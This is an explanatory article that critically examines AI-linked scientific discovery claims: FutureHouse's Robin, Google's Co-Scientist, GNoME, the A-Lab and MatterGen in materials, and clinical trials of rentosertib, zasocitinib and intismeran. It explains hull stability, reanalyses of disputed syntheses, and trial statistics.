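Robin's task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration. After searching the literature, it suggested helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments in ARPE-19 cells, a widely used human retinal cell line, and Robin analysed the data. An early hit that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased the cells' uptake. Robin then suggested ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, and it also increased uptake. A follow-up experiment that Robin proposed showed higher activity of ABCA1, a gene involved in removing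 fats from cells.

When FutureHouse announced the work in 2025, it said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. The claim is narrow because researchers had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration, reporting in 2015 that blocking one form of the enzyme reduced abnormal blood-vessel growth in a mouse model of the wet form. The cell results are evidence that ripasudil affects a process that may matter in the disease, but they do not show that the drug slows sight loss. To tell whether Robin picked better drugs than eye specialists would, researchers would need to test the specialists' choices in the same cells.

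Google tested its Co-Scientist on three problems, including finding drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists selected drugs from the system's suggestions and tested them on human cancer cell lines. At nanomolar concentrations, a compound called KIRA6 stopped one line from growing. KIRA6 was designed to block a protein called IRE1α, but other researchers had shown in 2019 that it also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias. This result therefore does not establish that the proposed mechanism was right.

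Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested drugs for liver scarring in organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human cells. Two of the three drug types that the Co-Scientist proposed reduced scarring, while neither of the two that Peltz chose did. Peltz's choices provide a comparison group, but a very small one. If two of the five drug types work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among the AI's three picks even if those picks were random. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

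The third problem was how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found, but not published, that the DNA packages itself with tails taken from different viruses. The Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first after two days. New Scientist then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that already described the DNA taking virus tails. Penadés thought the pieces had all been published and the system had put them together. Combining published findings is useful, but it is much less than the decade of laboratory work that some headlines said the system had repeated in two days.

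### From 1,000 designs to seven

The example below follows 1,000 protein designs through the whole procedure, using assumed rates. The first and fourth rates are close to what Anthropic found, and the others are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Step | Assumption | Designs left | Share of the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make and check | 95% can be produced | 950 | 95% |
| First binding test | 100 truly bind and the test detects 90 of them; it also gives a false signal for 34 others | 124 | 12.4% |
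| Controls for artefacts | They remove 30 false signals and 4 true binders | 90 | 9.0% |
| K_D below 100 nanomolar | Half of the 86 true binders pass, and one false signal | 44 | 4.4% |
| Function in cells | 20% of the 43 true binders work; the false signal does not | 9 | 0.9% |
| Second laboratory | 80% of results repeat | 7 | 0.7% |

A company could accurately report a hit rate of 12.4%, 4.4% or 0.7% for this set of designs, depending on where it stopped testing. The assumption about how many tight binders work in cells matters most, because few studies measure this. If only 5% did, about two designs would remain. None would have been tested in animals yet, and researchers would still have to find out whether the body breaks them down, whether the immune system attacks them and whether a factory can make them.

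## Making predicted materials and confirming what was made

Chemists who heat powders to make a predicted crystal have to work out afterwards what formed, whereas those who test a designed protein usually know what they have made because they specified its sequence. The heated powders may produce a mixture, or a compound that others reported decades ago. This problem has affected the best-known AI claims about materials. Those claims also start from a prediction that a crystal is stable, which is weaker evidence than it sounds.

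### Calculating whether a crystal is stable

To see how chemists calculate the energy above the hull, suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB. With the energy of the pure elements set at zero, DFT gives AB an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A model then proposes AB₂, for which DFT gives −0.38. That is far below the energy of the separate elements, but AB₂ could also break down into AB and leftover B. For every three atoms, two would end up in AB and one in pure B, with an average energy of (2 × −0.60 + 0)/3 = −0.40. AB₂ is therefore 0.02 eV per atom above the hull.

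Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing compounds researchers know about. If AB₂ had come out at −0.41, it would have been 0.01 below the old hull and counted as a newly discovered stable crystal. Suppose someone then finds AB₃ at −0.36. AB₂'s energy is still −0.41, but it can now break down into AB and AB₃, which average −0.44 in the right proportions, so it is 0.03 above the new hull and no longer counts as stable.

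These energies also describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero. In many real solids, two metals are randomly distributed over the same set of positions, which chemists call disorder. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom at every position, so databases of calculated crystals contain ordered versions, with each metal in its own positions. Heat favours the random arrangement. When two metals mix half and half, the advantage is kT ln 2 per shared position, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is 0.000086 eV per kelvin. At 1,000°C that is 0.076 eV. In MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, magnesium and nickel make up two of every ten atoms, so the advantage is about 0.015 eV per atom. The metals will mix unless ordering lowers the energy by more than that.

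Vibrations and defects, such as missing atoms, can change a crystal's stability too. In *Matbench Discovery*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) note that calculating these effects requires too much computation for large searches. They argue that the distance to the hull is the best available compromise because it strongly predicts stability under ordinary conditions.

The calculation also does not show how to make the material, though records of failed attempts can help chemists work that out. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 project in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making vanadium selenites.

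### Why small errors let through many unstable crystals

Because DFT is slow, researchers use faster machine-learning models to choose which crystals to run DFT on. The number of unstable crystals such a model lets through depends on how many lie close to the hull.

Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve and average 0.02 eV per atom in size. It screens 1,000 crystals that are 0.02 eV per atom below the hull, 3,000 that are 0.02 above it and 6,000 that are 0.10 above it. It would pass about 788 of the first group, about 636 of the second and almost none of the third, so about 45% of its picks would be unstable.

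Early models did badly on this task. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) reports that models classed 25% to 38% of unstable compounds as stable, and warns that the rate would be higher in a search for new materials. The models had learned to predict a compound's energy relative to its elements, which is the −0.38 in the example above, but stability depends on the much smaller difference between −0.38 and −0.40.

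Riebesell and colleagues designed their benchmark, Matbench Discovery, to reflect the decision that researchers face. A model could train on about 155,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties. It then had to classify a larger set of crystals that other researchers had generated by swapping elements in known structures. It received only a rough starting structure for each crystal, because finding the exact atomic positions would have required the DFT calculation that the model was meant to avoid.

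Scores have risen quickly. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of a model's picks that are stable with the share of stable crystals that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The best model in the December 2024 version of the paper scored 0.82. The leader on the Matbench Discovery website, added on 31 October 2026, scores 0.935. Its average error is 0.017 eV per atom, and about 93% of its picks are stable. Part of the gain comes from its training data of about 6.6 million crystals.

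Most crystals in the benchmark are easy to classify as stable or unstable, which helps explain why precision is 93% there but 55% in the example above. Their distances from the hull have a standard deviation of about 0.18 eV per atom, roughly ten times the leading model's average error. Stable crystals are also fairly common in the benchmark. Crystals selected by the leading model are 6.1 times as likely to be stable as random ones, which implies that about 15% of the benchmark's crystals are stable.

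In a real search, the share of candidates that are stable may be much lower. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* reports that eSEN-30M-OAM, a slightly older model, finds 92.3% of stable crystals and wrongly passes 1.3% of unstable ones. If those rates stayed the same but only 1% of candidates were stable, 42% of the model's picks would be stable.

The benchmark's correct answers also come from DFT, so even a model with a perfect score would have the same limitations as DFT with disorder, temperature and synthesis recipes.

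### What GNoME's numbers count

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's GNoME searched for stable crystals. Software generated more than a billion candidates, many of them by replacing some of the elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies and selected the most promising, and the team then calculated the energies of those using density functional theory (DFT). They added the results to the training data and repeated the cycle six times. The share of selected structures found to be stable in the DFT calculations rose from under 6% to over 80%. The paper calls this share a hit rate, although DFT is also a calculation rather than an experiment.

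GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull known before the project. Many of them displaced one another, as AB₃ displaced AB₂ in the example above, leaving 381,000 (17%) on the updated hull. The new structures also displaced at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable. Merchant and colleagues expect future discoveries to displace some of GNoME's crystals too.

The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), equates the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Those years measure the pace of calculation, and the figure seems to come from dividing 2.2 million by the 28,000 stable crystals that earlier computer searches had added in a decade. But those 28,000 were on the hull, so the comparable GNoME figure is 381,000, which gives about 136 years by the same measure.

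The team also checked some results with r²SCAN, a form of DFT that is more accurate but needs more computing power. About 84% of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 87% of the tested ones with four. These rates compare well with the 90% for the Materials Project's own crystals. If the whole list behaved the same way, 50,000 to 61,000 of the 381,000 crystals would no longer count as stable.

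The strongest experimental evidence that GNoME's list contains real compounds is that 736 of its structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, so these structures were not copied from its starting data.

Chemists have made 736 of the 381,000 crystals on GNoME's list, but that does not show what share of the list is real. Dividing the two numbers gives 0.2%, which is far too low as a success rate because hardly anyone has tried to make the rest. Chemists also chose compounds that interested them and that they thought they could make, and they seldom publish failures, so the number of attempts is unknown. The 736 successes would be a rate of 74% if they had attempted 1,000 of the crystals, or 7% if they had attempted 10,000. Measuring the real success rate would require drawing crystals from the list at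 random, trying to make each one and reporting every result.

The paper also compares GNoME's predictions with 3,182 compositions that researchers added to the Materials Project after March 2021. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, and the structure matched for 91% of those, so GNoME had found about 63% of the additions. This measures how much GNoME misses but gives little information about how many of its other predictions are wrong. The Materials Project also includes crystals that exist only as calculations, so a match does not show that a material has been made.

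### Whether GNoME's crystals are new, realistic and useful

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) argue that a valuable prediction should be novel, credible and useful. A novel compound is more than a trivial extension of a known one, and a credible compound is one that chemists could plausibly make. They looked through the first 250 entries in a public selection of GNoME's crystals, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. They found little evidence of compounds that met all three criteria.

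Their main objection concerns disorder. For example, GNoME predicts that terbium and samarium occupy separate positions in TbSmSeO₂. The two metals' ions have the same charge and differ in radius by only 4%, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix. The mixed version would have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, a known compound.

Artificial ordering also makes crystals less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri looked for signs of it by comparing the whole list with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for about a third of the entries. Of the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of the entries. This comparison is stronger evidence than the individual examples because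 it covers every entry.

All ten random entries had a close relative in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. The sample is small, but the true share is unlikely to be below about 74%. A close relative is still a different compound, however. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME found a new composition in one well-known family of alloys. They also observed that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds, so a much longer list of realistic relatives would be valuable.

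Some entries are not credible. TbSmF₃₀, for example, breaks the usual rules of chemical bonding and contains molecules of fluorine gas trapped in the solid. Other entries have little practical use. About 41,700 (11%) contain promethium, actinium, protactinium, technetium, neptunium or plutonium, all of which are radioactive. Actinium compounds are also impractical for batteries because a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium-227.

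Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and pointed out that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. This fairly answers any suggestion that the list is imaginary, but it doesn't address how many of the other entries are artificially ordered versions of known compounds.

### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to make powders of the predicted materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which Nature published on the same day as the GNoME paper, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

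Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in the corrected version of the paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The team chose targets that DFT placed within 0.01 eV per atom of the hull and that should survive in air. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. Software then used the pattern to identify the compounds and estimate the amount of each. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the results to suggest a better recipe.

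The software had no measured diffraction patterns for the targets, so it compared each product's pattern with one calculated from the predicted structure. DFT overestimates crystal volumes by about 4%. An error of that size would move a diffraction peak from 29.8 degrees to 29.3, enough to mistake one compound for a similar one. The team trained a model to correct for this, which cut the average volume error to 1.8%.

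Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, argued on social media that the A-Lab had misidentified several products and that others were already known, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports. Palgrave then joined chemists at Princeton for a full reanalysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

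| Problem | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the diffraction data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The product is correctly identified but already in the ICSD | 3 |

In the predicted Mg₃NiO₄ crystal, for example, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. In the disordered alternative, magnesium oxide and nickel oxide dissolve in each other, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the proportions. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide.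 That matches a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, and chemists have studied such mixtures for decades.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the 43 materials was new when the paper appeared. They had to reconstruct the diffraction data from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. But readers can see that the peak is missing without any fitting.

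The A-Lab team eventually corrected the paper. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The team also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The title no longer includes the word "novel".

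The corrected paper counts a product as a success if it is the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Under that definition, both sides can be right about many of the products, because the A-Lab made a compound of the intended composition and chemists had made the same disordered compound before. They still disagree about how good the fits are. Szymanski and colleagues say that all 36 patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is present, though many samples also contain prominent by-products.

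In the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for each target, which provide further evidence about whether the targets were new.

| Earlier report of a related material | Targets | Obtained | Share obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 44 | 38 | 86% |
| None found | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The 42 targets counted as obtained include the four inconclusive ones and two that needed extra grinding or heating by people. Even if the inconclusive ones were removed from the first row, its rate would be at least 77%. The A-Lab therefore did much better with compounds whose relatives chemists had already made. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 63% rate would not hold for truly unfamiliar crystals.

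The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, often for reasons that the stability calculation did not cover. Eleven involved reactions that were too slow, one recipe lost an ingredient to evaporation, and one product turned into a glass. In another case, the calculation itself was wrong. DFT calculations placed a competing compound, LaMnO₃, far above the hull, at 0.12 eV per atom, although chemists make it routinely. This error made the target La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable when it probably was not. The team saw no clear relation between calculated stability and success among the 57 targets, but they had chosen only targets close to the hull, so the comparison could not show whether crystals far above it are harder to make.

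### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen, unlike GNoME, starts from a requested property. In its main demonstration, the team asked for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals, and MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆. Chemists made a disordered version with a measured bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, 16% below the target. Few crystals have been generated by AI for a requested property, then made and measured.

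Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the product was not new. Chemists first reported TaCrO₄, a compound of the same three elements, in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. Tantalum and chromium share positions at random in that structure, as they do in Microsoft's sample. The dimensions of the two crystals agree to within 0.6%. Their published descriptions differ only because the two teams described the same arrangement from different starting points. TaCrO₄ was in the set of known crystals that Microsoft used to check for novelty, but the check did not match it to the ordered TaCr₂O₆.

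The remaining difference is in the proportions of the metals. TaCrO₄ has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while Microsoft reported twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt refitted Microsoft's diffraction data and found 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, plus a chromium oxide impurity of 10% by weight. Microsoft's fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. Juelsholt's fit matches the data better but relies on a guess about the instrument, and Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

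Even if Microsoft's proportions are right, they describe one point in a continuous series of mixtures that chemists already knew. Juelsholt accepts that researchers disagree about whether such a point counts as a new material. It could still count as one if it had unusually good properties. But TaCrO₄, the older compound, has a reported bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, which is closer to the design target than that of the compound MatterGen proposed.

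### How far predicted crystals are from known ones

In 2026, researchers tested how typical such predictions are by mapping 167,500 entries from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database so that similar structures were close together. They divided the map into communities of related crystals and replayed the discoveries in chronological order. About 83% of new formulas joined an existing community. The rate at which new communities formed fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s.

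The researchers then placed predicted crystals on maps frozen at earlier dates. Known crystals they had held back fitted best, followed by MatterGen's. GNoME's came next, about level with the theoretical crystals in the Materials Project, and two other databases of calculated crystals fitted worse. Other computed collections are therefore also far from known chemistry, so the problem is not limited to AI.

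If a predicted crystal lies near known ones, that is good evidence that chemists can make it, as the A-Lab's results also suggest, but also a reason to suspect that they already have. MatterGen's high ranking may partly reflect compounds that had already been made, like its tantalum chromium oxide. A crystal far from every community of known crystals would be more original but riskier to spend months on.

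### Checking a claimed new material

To show that a synthesis worked, chemists need a nearly pure sample. Leeman and colleagues say the A-Lab's threshold of 50% is far below the usual standard. Impurities can make even a careful measurement misleading, because many chemical analyses report the average composition of the whole powder. If Juelsholt's figures for the MatterGen sample are right, chromium makes up 57% of the metal atoms in the main crystal, but the chromium oxide impurity would raise the average for the powder to 64%, close to the 67% that Microsoft intended. An analysis of the whole powder would therefore make it look as if the crystal had roughly the intended composition.

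To identify a material correctly, researchers have to try to prove their own claim wrong. Leeman and colleagues recommend first trying to explain the diffraction pattern with known compounds, including leftover ingredients and anything else the elements could form. If those fit equally well, a new material isn't needed to explain the data. X-rays sometimes can't distinguish an ordered arrangement of atoms from a disordered one. They scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. The A-Lab claimed an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony on this kind of evidence. The disordered version is related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose tin-containing variants were used in ancient Egypt.

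A search for earlier reports has to allow for disorder, substitution between similar metals, and different descriptions of the same crystal. Software can do much of this before synthesis. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* describes a method that found the closest ICSD matches for all 43 A-Lab products within seconds, including two with exactly the same composition. The ICSD lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones, so someone still has to read the older literature.

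A material's usefulness depends on its measured properties and on the alternatives already available. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 of GNoME's crystals as promising lithium conductors for batteries. To show that one of them is useful, chemists would have to make it, confirm its structure, measure its conductivity, compare the result with electrolytes already in use and test it with real electrodes.

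## Reading the clinical trials of AI-linked drugs

A clinical trial is the drug equivalent of testing an electrolyte in a working battery. Of the AI-linked drugs with trial results, one has beaten an approved competitor, another has shown promise in a trial too small to be conclusive, and at least five have failed. None had FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its tracker, on 18 November 2026.

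### What to look for in a trial report

A trial's primary endpoint is the main measure of success, which the sponsor names in advance. Researchers also record many secondary measures, and a useless drug can look good on some of them by luck. If they compare such a drug with a placebo on ten unrelated measures, at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

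An arm is a group of patients who all get the same treatment. The size of each arm matters more than the total, since a trial with 72 patients in four equal arms has only 18 in each. The margin of error for an average from 18 patients is about three times as wide as for an average from 180.

Improvement since the start of treatment is weak evidence by itself, because some patients get better anyway. Comparison with a placebo arm shows whether the drug has an effect, and comparison with an arm on an existing drug shows whether the new one is better. Random assignment makes the arms similar at the start. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their expectations can't bias the results towards one arm.

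How long a trial should run depends on the disease. Sixteen weeks is enough to see whether skin clears, but not whether a drug slows a lung disease that progresses over years.

Dropouts can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 30 of 100 patients would improve with or without the drug, and side effects cause 30 of the other 70 to drop out. Of the 70 patients who finish the trial, 30 have improved, or 43%. If everyone in the placebo arm finished, only 30% would have improved. A good report gives the number who finished in each arm and explains how the analysts handled the dropouts.

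A trial may measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as clear skin or longer survival, or only a proxy, such as a protein level in the blood. A drug can change a proxy without helping anyone.

### Rentosertib's 71-patient trial

Rentosertib is a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and the established drugs slow the decline without reversing it. Insilico's paper on the drug's early development, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describes a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers that supported the drug's safety.

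The Phase 2a trial was randomised and double-blind, and enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Seventeen took a placebo and 18 took each of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. After 12 weeks, researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. It had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) in patients on 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo.

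*AI Meets IPF*, an account of the trial by Insilico, gives 95% confidence intervals for both averages. The interval for the 60 mg arm runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL, and the one for the placebo arm from −116.1 to 75.6 mL. The first excludes zero, but it describes only the change since the start of treatment. The drug's effect is the difference between the arms, 118.7 mL. The two intervals extend about 87.5 and 95.9 mL on either side of their averages, so the margin of error for the difference is roughly

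√(87.5² + 95.9²) = 130 mL.

The plausible range for the drug's effect is therefore about −11 to 249 mL. The data fit a large benefit well, but they are also barely consistent with no benefit.

That range also doesn't account for the other two doses tested. If rentosertib did nothing, the best of three doses would beat the placebo by this much about 8% of the time. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the benefit rose with the dose, which luck alone would produce less often. But two of the three dosing schedules each give 60 mg a day, so the trial had little power to establish a trend.

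With so few patients, one odd measurement can also skew the result. In one placebo patient, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment, so the true starting value was uncertain. A 600 mL error in one of 17 patients would shift the arm's average by 35 mL, nearly a third of the apparent effect. Insilico's team repeated the analysis without this patient and a similar patient on the lowest dose.

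Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the top dose completed it, compared with 88% of those on the placebo. The result of one published analysis depends on the assumption that patients with missing measurements would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. If 98.4 mL were the average for the 12 who finished, and the other six had done only as well as the placebo group, the average for all 18 would be 59 mL.

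Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver injury or poor liver function. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an older drug for the disease. The combination may have caused the liver problems, which would matter because many patients already take nintedanib. Buntz also reports an average gain of 187.8 mL among patients not taking the older drugs. About half of all participants were not taking them, so this average probably comes from around nine people.

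The primary endpoint was safety, and the trial met it, since side effects were about as common in every arm. Such trials include enough patients to look for common harms, but not enough to measure a benefit precisely. Even for safety, 18 patients per arm is few, because a side effect that affects one patient in ten has a 15% chance of not appearing in an arm of that size.

Blood tests gave some support for the proposed mechanism. Levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in patients on the highest dose and tended to fall further in those whose lung capacity improved. The result was exploratory, and a fall in a blood protein doesn't show that scars in the lung are healing.

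Insilico's accounts differ in emphasis on whether the findings apply outside China. In the journal paper, the researchers list as limitations that the participants were similar to one another, the trial arms were small, and the follow-up was short. In *AI Meets IPF*, they are optimistic that the results apply worldwide, because scans and clinical data suggest that the participants resemble patients elsewhere. A parallel Phase 2a trial in the United States was still enrolling when they wrote this in 2025.

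### What the Phase 3 trial can settle

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped Phase 2b, in which a company usually compares doses in a larger group, and went straight to Phase 3 in China. That saves years, but the choice of dose is then based on groups of 18 patients in the earlier trial. Skipping Phase 2b is also a reason to put rentosertib's chance of approval somewhat below the usual 50% or so for drugs in Phase 3, many of which have passed larger Phase 2 trials.

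The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. Researchers will give 320 patients at 47 centres in China either rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity, according to GeneOnline. The trial tests benefit directly and over a more realistic period. Forced vital capacity is still partly a proxy for what patients care about, such as breathlessness and survival, but specialists widely accept it.

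A recent trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, helps show whether 320 patients are enough. It enrolled 1,177 patients for 52 weeks, and those on the higher dose lost an average of 114.7 mL of lung capacity, as AJMC (2025) reports. Patients on the placebo lost 183.5 mL, so the drug reduced the loss by about 69 mL over the year. Rentosertib's apparent effect after only 12 weeks was larger, but small trials that attract attention often overestimate the benefit, just as a model's top-ranked molecule tends to perform worse than predicted.

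Insilico's trial would have about a 97% chance of detecting a benefit of 119 mL, but only about a 61% chance of detecting one of 69 mL. These estimates assume that its two arms are equal in size and that the yearly change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 275 mL, roughly as it did in the nerandomilast trial. If rentosertib is only as good as nerandomilast, the trial could easily miss the benefit.

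*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028 and have initial results by December 2029, with approval possible in September 2030.

### Zasocitinib against a placebo and two rivals

The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger. Takeda ran two double-blind Phase 3 trials in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 patients with moderate-to-severe psoriasis. In each trial, some patients took zasocitinib, some took a placebo, and some took Otezla, an older pill. The two primary endpoints compared zasocitinib with the placebo at week 16 by the share of patients whose doctors rated their skin clear or almost clear, and the share whose PASI score, which combines the area and severity of the disease, fell by at least 75%.

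The table shows the first of these endpoints and two stricter measures from Takeda (2026). PASI 90 means the score fell by at least 90%, and PASI 100 means completely clear skin. Each cell gives the smaller trial's result first.

| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Otezla | Placebo | Zasocitinib rate divided by Otezla rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear | 71.4%, 69.2% | 32.1%, 29.7% | 10.7%, 12.6% | 2.2, 2.3 |
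| PASI 90 | 61.3%, 51.9% | 16.8%, 15.9% | 5.0%, 4.0% | 3.6, 3.3 |
| PASI 100 | 33.4%, 25.2% | 2.9%, 4.3% | 0.7%, 1.1% | 11.5, 5.9 |

On the first measure, about six more patients in every ten had clear or almost clear skin on zasocitinib than on the placebo. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large in two separate trials.

The last column shows how much a headline ratio depends on the measure. Patients were about twice as likely to get almost clear skin on zasocitinib as on Otezla, but 6 to 12 times as likely to get completely clear skin. The ratios are larger for the stricter standards because very few patients on Otezla reach them. The gap in percentage points varies less, at 39 in the first row and 21 to 31 in the last.

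In June 2026 Takeda announced the result of a third Phase 3 trial, which compared zasocitinib with its rival Sotyktu. The trial was randomised and double-blind, and 606 patients took one drug or the other for 16 weeks (Takeda, 2026). The primary endpoint was completely clear skin. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib achieved this, against 13.9% on Sotyktu. The difference is 22.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the arms were equal in size. Roughly one extra patient has clear skin for every four or five who take zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu.

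This comparison is also the most informative trial so far about the design of an AI-linked molecule. Both drugs block TYK2 through the same site, so zasocitinib's advantage must come from the molecule or its dose, not from a better target. Patients took 30 mg of zasocitinib or 6 mg of Sotyktu, and a higher dose of Sotyktu might have narrowed the gap. The result fits the laboratory finding that zasocitinib is far more selective, which could allow stronger doses. The trial doesn't show that chemists needed the software to find such a molecule.

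In the two placebo-controlled trials, 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had an adverse event by week 16, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on Otezla. An adverse event is any medical problem that arises during treatment, whatever its cause. The common ones here were colds, similar infections and acne. Serious events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on Otezla. Takeda calls the drug generally well tolerated and found no new safety signals, but the higher rate of serious events deserves a reviewer's attention. The heart problems and blood clots linked to drugs that block related enzymes are rare, so ruling them out will take far more patients and time.

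Takeda also reports that over 90% of patients who had responded at week 40 and stayed on the drug kept their improvement to week 60. This is good evidence that the benefit lasts in people who get it, but the figure leaves out everyone whose skin had not improved enough at week 40.

The FDA has started a priority review of zasocitinib, and a decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). European regulators are also reviewing the drug. About nine in ten drugs that reach this stage win approval, and nothing obvious in zasocitinib's results suggests worse odds.

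### Intismeran and the algorithm that picks its targets

Intismeran, from Moderna and Merck, is a cancer treatment made separately for each patient. Technicians sequence the patient's tumour, and an algorithm picks mutations that the immune system might recognise. Moderna then makes a strand of messenger RNA that carries instructions for up to 34 mutated protein fragments. The patient's cells produce the fragments, which should prompt the immune system to attack the tumour. Patients also take Keytruda, an established drug that removes a brake on immune cells.

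In 2026 the companies announced that INTerpath-001, a Phase 3 trial in melanoma, had met two endpoints. Primack and Rychlewski consider the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage application of AI in medicine. Surgeons had already removed the patients' tumours, and the comparison group took Keytruda with a placebo. The first endpoint, recurrence-free survival, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The second is the time until the cancer spreads to a distant part of the body or the patient dies. Both endpoints matter to patients, but meeting them does not establish that people live longer overall. It means only that the differences were statistically significant, so a reader also needs the size of the effect to judge how much patients gain.

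The larger Phase 3 trial confirmed a promising but uncertain result from Phase 2. In the Phase 2 trial of 157 patients, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, 24 of the 107 patients on the combination (22%) died or had their cancer return, compared with 20 of the 50 on Keytruda alone (40%). The estimated reduction in risk was 44%, but the confidence interval just included no effect, much as it does for rentosertib.

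The trials strongly support the treatment as a whole but provide only weak evidence about the algorithm. Intismeran can carry 34 fragments, so it might have succeeded even with a mediocre method of choosing mutations. If each fragment independently has a 5% chance of provoking a useful immune response, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 34 will. An algorithm twice as accurate would raise that to 97%.

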